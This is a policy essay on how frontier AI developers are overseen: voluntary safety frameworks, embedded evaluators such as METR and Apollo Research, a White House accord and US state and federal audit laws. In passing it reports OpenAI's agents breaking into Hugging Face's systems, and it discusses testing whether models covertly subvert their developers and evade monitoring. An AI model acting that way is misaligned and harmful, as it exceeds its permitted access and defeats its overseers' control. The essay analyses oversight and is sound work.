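Defenders of voluntary frameworks argue that a company which publishes a standard will face consequences for breaking it, because customers, staff, journalists and governments will notice. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it needed to meet its ASL-3 standard. It put the standard into effect in May 2025, when no outside body was forcing it to. This is Anthropic's own account, but the safeguards exist, even though customers who encounter them would often prefer to be without them.

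Anthropic has also made sacrifices that no framework required. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the ways the company had disappointed him, including version 3 of its framework, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list that included very aggressive filtering of biological content and a delay to the Mythos model. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were substantial sacrifices. They may reflect the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders more than concern for their reputation, in which case the public is relying on who happens to run the company.

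The promise to pause was a harder test, and concern for reputation did not stop Anthropic from changing it. Most mainstream coverage described the change as Anthropic walking back its core safety promise. Nine months later, the company was preparing what could be the largest stock-market flotation ever. It might have done even better if it had kept the promise, but it could plainly withstand any penalty.

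The November determination is also weaker evidence for the effect of reputation than it first appears. Anthropic was candid in declaring the threshold met, and could have kept quiet for longer. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, and investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of one. Under version 3, the declaration also did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. A company has less reason to avoid a bad result when the consequences are small, so version 3 may have made the judgement more honest by weakening them.

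Concern for reputation best holds a company to its promises when they are precise enough for outsiders to see when it has broken them. Anthropic could be three days late because it had promised three months, and critics could accuse it of abandoning a pause because it had promised one. A developer that had promised only to test "where appropriate" would have had no specific commitment to miss or retract. If the penalty for a broken promise falls mainly on companies that made a clear one, a company can best protect its reputation by promising less. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that control over a model depends on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

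## Outside evaluators admitted on the developer's terms

Outside evaluators can judge a developer's testing much better from inside the company than from its published documents. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let such evaluators in. The evaluators run tests, read internal records and publish conclusions. The developer decides what they can see, agrees on the scope with them and can remove confidential material from their reports.

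Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The evaluators are "embedded", meaning they work inside the company, ideally with about the same access as an employee.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review sets out its four layers of control for companies that develop and deploy frontier models:

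1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including any ability to help with hacking or with biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
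4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

Under the accord, the outside auditor examines the company's controls, which may not require any new test of a model. The accord doesn't define independence or set a technical standard for what the auditor must test. A company can choose its own auditor, pay it and keep the report private. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency supervises it and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

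The National Law Review suggests that a general requirement for effective controls and independent testing may age better than detailed technical rules. The two coding tests that OpenAI abandoned support this, but they justify only leaving the names of tests out of the accord. A definition of an independent auditor, or a duty to publish an audit summary, would not go out of date when the next model came out.

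### Voluntary testing by governments

The executive order of 2 June takes a similar approach to testing by the US government. MeriTalk reports that the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so a developer offering all 30 would just meet the evaluators' standard of 20 or more. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer could offer four days, or none, without breaking any rule.

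OpenAI and Anthropic were giving government testers early access by agreement well before the order. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes, now CAISI and AISI, among the outside testers it had worked with. It said outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Testing both is better than testing a checkpoint alone, because assessors can see whether a problem they found early remains in the final version. OpenAI also said it reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which lets it decide which findings to include.

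Government testers have security clearances and don't depend on developers for their income. But under a voluntary agreement, they have no more power than a private evaluator to insist on another week of testing or stop a launch. When a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, AISI could report the gap but could not make OpenAI wait. Gottheimer's bill would change this in the United States by generally requiring developers to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deployment.

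### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a source quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

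| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees; no end date announced | Six people for four months from Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Company computers, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs |
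| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever lies outside the access agreed for each assessment |
| Questions | METR can report on risks, incidents and company practices | A set topic for each assessor |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion (Apollo Research's terms) |
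| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction | OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain what the redactions do to its conclusions |

The biggest difference is in what evaluators can learn by default. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories. OpenAI provides what the assessment requires. The difference matters most for problems nobody expects. For instance, neither of Osier's two testing teams knew about the company's unfiltered internal model. An evaluator with an employee's access might hear about such a model in a meeting, but one with access to a single training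 run probably wouldn't.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could still hide something important. Developers can read much of what current models are thinking because the models reason in words. If a design change moved more of that reasoning into numbers people can't read, monitoring would become harder, and evaluators might need to know about the design to understand why. One person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that disputes arise because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks.

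#### Choice of questions

OpenAI has given each assessor a subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitoring.
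- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

Within these limits, some assessors have real freedom. METR will set its own priorities inside the training run and decide which searches and experiments to do next. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. On 1 October, Apollo published a post about four claims that every developer's safety case should make about scheming, so the claims it will examine seem to be largely its own idea. If they are, OpenAI has let an outsider write part of the standard.

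#### Redaction and staff interviews

Companies have good reasons to want some redactions. Details of safety work could help criminals, and details of training could help rivals. Evaluators also have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

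Apollo Research has also agreed not to publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an Osier engineer tells an evaluator that the company's monitoring was off for a weekend while a model was training. If the logs confirm this, the evaluator can publish it. If there are no logs and Osier declines to confirm the story, the evaluator can tell readers only that Osier declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects a company from an employee's mistake or grudge, but it also lets the company keep a true account out of the report when the records are missing.

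Evaluators can publish criticism under terms like these. After METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions, METR published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each place where private evidence influenced its conclusions. This evidence included Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public report.

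Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models should have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August Risk Report does not meet the last condition. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

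#### Payment and the right to leave

Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which means, for example, that they should not own shares in the company or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can afford to charge nothing for its risk assessments because donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

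An evaluator that doesn't need the developer's money can threaten to leave if the developer withholds something important. The threat is stronger if the evaluator can then explain publicly why it left. CNA's account of Anthropic's terms and ITPro's account of OpenAI's mention neither a right to do this nor any notice that a developer must give before ending the work. METR may also be reluctant to leave, because it would lose access it can't get elsewhere.

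#### Six people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compared its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined practice behind them. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

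He is right that six people can't check everything, especially at a company that could temporarily move 150 engineers to security work after one set of incidents. But a small team can find serious problems if it chooses well what to test. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and someone from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. In both cases, skilled outsiders quickly found problems that the companies' own staff had missed. Six evaluators are still better able to find problems than to certify that there are none, because these exercises don't show how many other weaknesses remain.

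### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

If Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised only that the company would give outside evaluators more access, it has done so through the November agreements. But he was responding to Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz understands him to have promised the same. On that reading, OpenAI hasn't yet kept the promise.

Part of the scheme resembles AAL-2, the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. Apollo Research's team will work within OpenAI. Assessors can get access to source code, training data and unreleased models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. This is much more access than the public product gives, or than SecureBio had in its four days with Astra.

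But OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each assessment, while employee-level access would let them follow a problem into areas nobody had planned to examine. Apollo Research argued on 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with that level of access. It said tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems, because these problems arise much earlier in development. Two days later Apollo asked for access that was persistent as well as deep, but it then accepted a four-month project, which it called a pilot.

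OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord requires only an independent assessment of a company's controls, which is a much easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge by citing only the accord. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI's best defence is that the agreements are only a first phase, with more embedded work to follow, and that several groups with different expertise may notice more than one group would.

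Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with making the agreements when nobody was forcing it to, while ITPro's view is that political pressure forced it. California sued the company the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Both views are partly right, since no law required the agreements but OpenAI had strong reasons to be seen making them. It may become less willing to extend the access if the pressure fades.

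### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

METR's November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the best public example of what such access can produce. McCandlish says the work began well before the embedded scheme and is separate from it. Anthropic still played a similar role, inviting METR in, supplying the data and asking for redactions.

METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. According to Scripps News, METR's main finding was that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. This finding is relevant to Anthropic's own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

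METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself and found no shortage of computing power or data that was about to slow it, so the acceleration might start to compound. Its researchers understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's staff described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon.

METR gave several reasons for caution. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's team also disagreed about some of the conclusions.

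The access improved public knowledge by letting METR correct the impression left by Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic let METR publish the criticism in the month it planned to sell shares to the public. But investors may like to hear that a company has doubled its pace, so the case is a weak test of whether Anthropic would let METR publish a finding that hurt its business.

METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. McCandlish accepted that they make it harder for other people to check METR's work. But he said Anthropic had decided not to reveal exactly what was driving the speed-up, because the information is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

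McCandlish's argument is convincing for the methods that make research faster. If Anthropic has found a better way to use AI agents in research, publishing it would help every rival speed up. The argument is less convincing for estimates of how much faster the research has become, since an estimate wouldn't show a rival how to achieve the same speedup. The argument also doesn't rule out showing the evidence privately to a second evaluator or a government institute, which could check METR's conclusions without publishing the methods.

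Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers can rely on that report much as METR's own staff could, whereas for the November report they have to rely more on METR's judgement and honesty.

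### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and the two sides disagree about whether contact with outside evaluators was the reason.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings, over several months, that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he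 was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that the message to the remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside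 AI safety organisation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI replied that the misconduct went further than that.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to explain a company's systems to an evaluator has to decide many times a week whether a detail is necessary context or a leak, and a company that wanted to remove him could probably find a conversation that broke its rules.

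Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR has not come true so far. Within weeks METR published its work on OpenAI's monitoring, and in November OpenAI chose it as one of the four assessors. The researchers' other fear, that staff would become afraid to talk, is harder to check because an evaluator can't count the remarks that nervous employees withhold. OpenAI's rule about attestation may add to the problem if employees expect the company to ask who said what. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trusted that they were private.

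### Which decisions move outside the company

These schemes mostly change who runs the test and who judges the result, which are two of the six decisions in an audit. METR and Apollo Research can design their own experiments and reach conclusions that the company dislikes. But the companies' own teams still run most of the tests and can judge the same evidence differently, as Anthropic and METR did over the pace of research.

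The companies still choose the tester, and an evaluator they don't invite can't get access. Who pays varies by evaluator.

The company also largely sets the standard. Apollo Research may have written the claims that it will test at OpenAI, but neither scheme includes a pass mark that a model must meet before release. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could not stop it from saying so, but Anthropic's executives would still decide whether to release the model.

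Developers therefore still choose how intensively their models are tested, even though these evaluators can test much harder than most outsiders could before. OpenAI decided which training run METR would examine, and both companies could offer less next year. In these arrangements, only the accord's board committee, whose members are directors of the company, has a stated duty to see that someone fixes the problems the evaluators find.

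## Laws that check a developer against its own safety plan

OpenAI and Anthropic could offer outside evaluators less next year, because no law requires what they offer now. A legislature can limit that freedom by requiring a developer to follow its published safety framework. The developer still chooses how intensively to test, but it breaks the law if it doesn't do the testing it promised.

This design suits a legislature that doesn't know how to test a frontier model, since the statute doesn't have to name any tests. But the state can enforce only what the developer has promised.

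### Three state laws

California went first. Its SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the vetoed SB 1047. The main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they:

- set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess whether a model has reached them
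- reduce the risks and decide whether to release the model
- use outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protect the model's weights from theft
- manage risks from models that only their own staff use.

The law requires a developer to describe how it does these things but lets the developer decide how much to do. It also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The bad medical advice that one of Osier's teams found would probably fall outside it. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outsiders took part in them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

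New York's RAISE Act was stricter before it was amended. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that developers could not write for themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments. The amended law dropped this prohibition and closely follows California's law. It also lacks the annual independent audit that was in an earlier draft. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

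Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the earlier laws as relying on documents that developers write and compliance that they report themselves. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, adds a requirement that developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Otherwise it borrows heavily from the two earlier laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

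| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Main duties apply above | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Who checks the framework against practice | State officials, if they suspect a breach | State officials, if they suspect a breach | An independent auditor, every year |
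| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer their models nationwide. If so, the strictest of the three laws matters most, and from 2028 that will be Illinois's.

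### The Illinois audit

The Illinois auditor's two main jobs are to report whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework and to assess the internal controls meant to ensure that it complies. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including outside evaluations and the risks of using frontier models internally, so an auditor could ask about a model like Osier's unfiltered internal version.

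The Act also sets conditions for the auditor's competence, independence and access to the company's materials. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would require a similar annual compliance audit and sets out such conditions in detail. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read sensitive material on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the framework and assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

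"Substantially" allows for small lapses, so finishing evaluations three days late, as Anthropic did, would probably be acceptable. Its missing elicitation techniques are harder to judge because they could have changed the results, but leaving them out would count as a departure only if Anthropic had promised them in its framework.

According to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, publish a redacted version, and send copies to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. How well the state can check the auditor's reasoning depends on what the developer removes from those copies, but the full report will at least still exist if state lawyers demand it in an investigation. Under the federal bill, the US attorney general would get only a redacted version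 of the compliance audit, even on request, although under another clause a Commerce Department official would get an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the Illinois bill because auditors would have to make subjective judgements without a standard. Supporters reply that the law fills a gap left by slow federal action and applies only to the most capable models, which justifies having some law but doesn't answer TechNet's objection. A better answer is that the auditor does have a standard, which is the developer's own framework. If the framework promises evaluations every three months, the auditor mostly has to check dates. If it promises "appropriate" testing, two competent auditors could disagree, and TechNet's complaint is fair, but the developer chose that wording. A developer that dislikes subjective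 audits can make them more objective by writing more precise promises, though the law gives it a reason to write vaguer ones.

### Two developers under the same audit

Suppose Osier has a rival, Alder, and each releases four models a year. Osier promises in its framework to do "appropriate" testing for hacking ability before each release, and it spends one day on its 40 exercises every time. Alder promises in its framework that outsiders will red-team each model for 20 days before release. It keeps this promise for the first three releases, but stops the fourth round after 14 days, when a rival is about to launch.

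The auditor finds nothing to report at Osier. At Alder it finds a material departure from the framework, made for commercial reasons, and it has to describe this in a report that Alder must publish. Suppose now that each day of testing reduces the chance of missing a serious flaw as much as it did in the earlier example of three developers and a 20-day minimum:

| | Osier | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing promised in a year | None stated | 80 |
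| Days of testing done | 4 | 74 |
| Chance of missing a flaw in the least-tested release | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Expected number of missed flaws in a year | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Audit result | Complied | Departed from its framework |

Alder's worst release was much safer than any of Osier's, yet only Alder might pay a penalty. Next year it could promise 10 days. California's law would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody could block it.

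Publishing the frameworks helps somewhat, because customers, journalists and legislators can read both, see that Osier promises almost nothing, and ask why. This works only if they read beyond the audit result, since a headline saying that Osier "complied" and Alder didn't would mislead them.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the plan that the law enforces. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent this.

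A compliance auditor might still catch failures like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. The company believed the safeguard was working, and a check of the system could have shown that it wasn't. This kind of audit is good at finding promises that a company wrongly thinks it is keeping, but it can't make the company promise more.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's SB 53, the first of these laws, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November under older, more general law rather than SB 53. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) gives the two claims as public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

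Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. His complaint is therefore about how safely the company ran its tests, not how much it tested.

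The state relies on OpenAI's own words more broadly than a framework law would, because its argument applies to any public statement, whether or not it appears in a safety framework. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, and he calls its safety promises deceptive. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replies that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

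Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices he describes. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that he is seeking $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum. Counting each of the 80 alleged incidents once would bring the total to $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. The order would matter far more than the money, because a court could require secure test environments and working monitors even if OpenAI had never promised them, which an auditor checking a framework could not do.

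Lawsuits would be a slow way to regulate testing. The attack came in July, Bonta opened his investigation in September and sued in November, and a trial could be years away. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. A state with a right to regular audit reports would start with better information, at least on the subjects the framework covers.

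### How earlier audit laws worked

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows the risk of allowing discretion. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no posted audit might therefore be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions. Neither the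 investigators nor a job applicant could tell these cases apart from outside.

Nearly all the audits they found showed impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and a value below 0.8 is usually taken as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that the law didn't apply to its tool and post nothing. If enough employers did this, the published audits would look good even if many tools were unfair.

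The city also did not look very hard for violations. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The frontier laws avoid the worst of this problem. A New York employer could decide whether the audit applied to it, but an AI developer can't easily deny that it trained a model with 10^26 operations or earned $500 million, and so few companies qualify that a missing audit report would be obvious. The developer can still decide what the audit is about, though.

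The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the Illinois design. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the systemic risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks. Every year they must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance. The European Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first audit reports came out in late 2024. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

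An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform keeps the public archive of advertisements that the Act requires, but judging whether the platform studied its risks well enough is much harder. The Commission's audit rules require each platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and in the first round some auditors also used the platform's definitions of terms that the Act leaves undefined. So even when a legislature writes the standard, vague wording can let the company decide much of what it means.

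Still, the European audits are stronger than the Illinois one in one important respect. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform met the law's requirements, so it can find a risk assessment inadequate even if the platform did everything it had planned. It is hard to say how much good this has done, because the duties reached all the largest platforms at about the same time, leaving no similar unaudited platforms for comparison.

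### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, combines both approaches. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | What the bill adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, including its risk assessments and their results |
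| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | A published framework, and an annual audit of compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier of whether the safeguards are adequate |

The spending tests resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they spend on AI research. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds as technology changes but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let a small company build a dangerous model, the official could not extend the law to that company.

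For large developers, the bill resembles Illinois's approach, except that the under secretary would also have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The under secretary could use this power to require a certain amount of testing, though the bill doesn't say so directly. Osier's promise of "appropriate" testing might then no longer be enough.

#### Who judges whether the safeguards are enough

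For the very large developers, an independent verification organization can find a safety framework inadequate even if the developer has followed it fully. To get a licence, the organization submits a plan of its methods and benchmarks, and the under secretary has to find every part of the plan adequate. The organization then reports at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first. A verifier can lose its licence if it missed that a model lacked acceptable safeguards.

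This moves much of the choice of testing intensity out of the company, but the standard the verifier applies is looser than it sounds. Under the US House of Representatives bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard compares releasing the model with not having it, so a model can pass even if its developer tests far too little. In the first Osier illustration, the company stopped testing with $200 million of expected harm remaining, far more than was best for the public. If Osier's model were worth $1 billion to the public, it would still pass.

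TechNet's objection to the Illinois audit is also stronger here. Someone has to weigh a model's future benefits against the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and two honest verifiers could reach very different answers.

The bill is even weaker on what happens after a bad report. A developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or submit a response. Refusing to make the corrections is not itself an offence, although the under secretary's regulations could make some of them compulsory. To stop a model, the secretary of commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and issue an emergency order, which carries fines of up to $10 million a day. A developer could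 therefore keep selling a model that the verifier considers inadequate but that does not meet the threshold for an emergency order.

#### State laws

As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The largest developers would face a stricter audit than Illinois requires, but some others would face none. For example, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years could be subject to the Illinois audit requirement but not the federal one.

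General laws that don't single out AI developers would remain in force, so a suit like Bonta's, based on nuisance and unfair competition, would probably still be possible.

Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Industry groups want a single national rulebook, which a federal minimum would not give them. Their complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker here than for most laws, since Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws substantially harmonised. The main difference is the Illinois audit.

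#### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. Instead, by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, which would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

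Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto a bill. He has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

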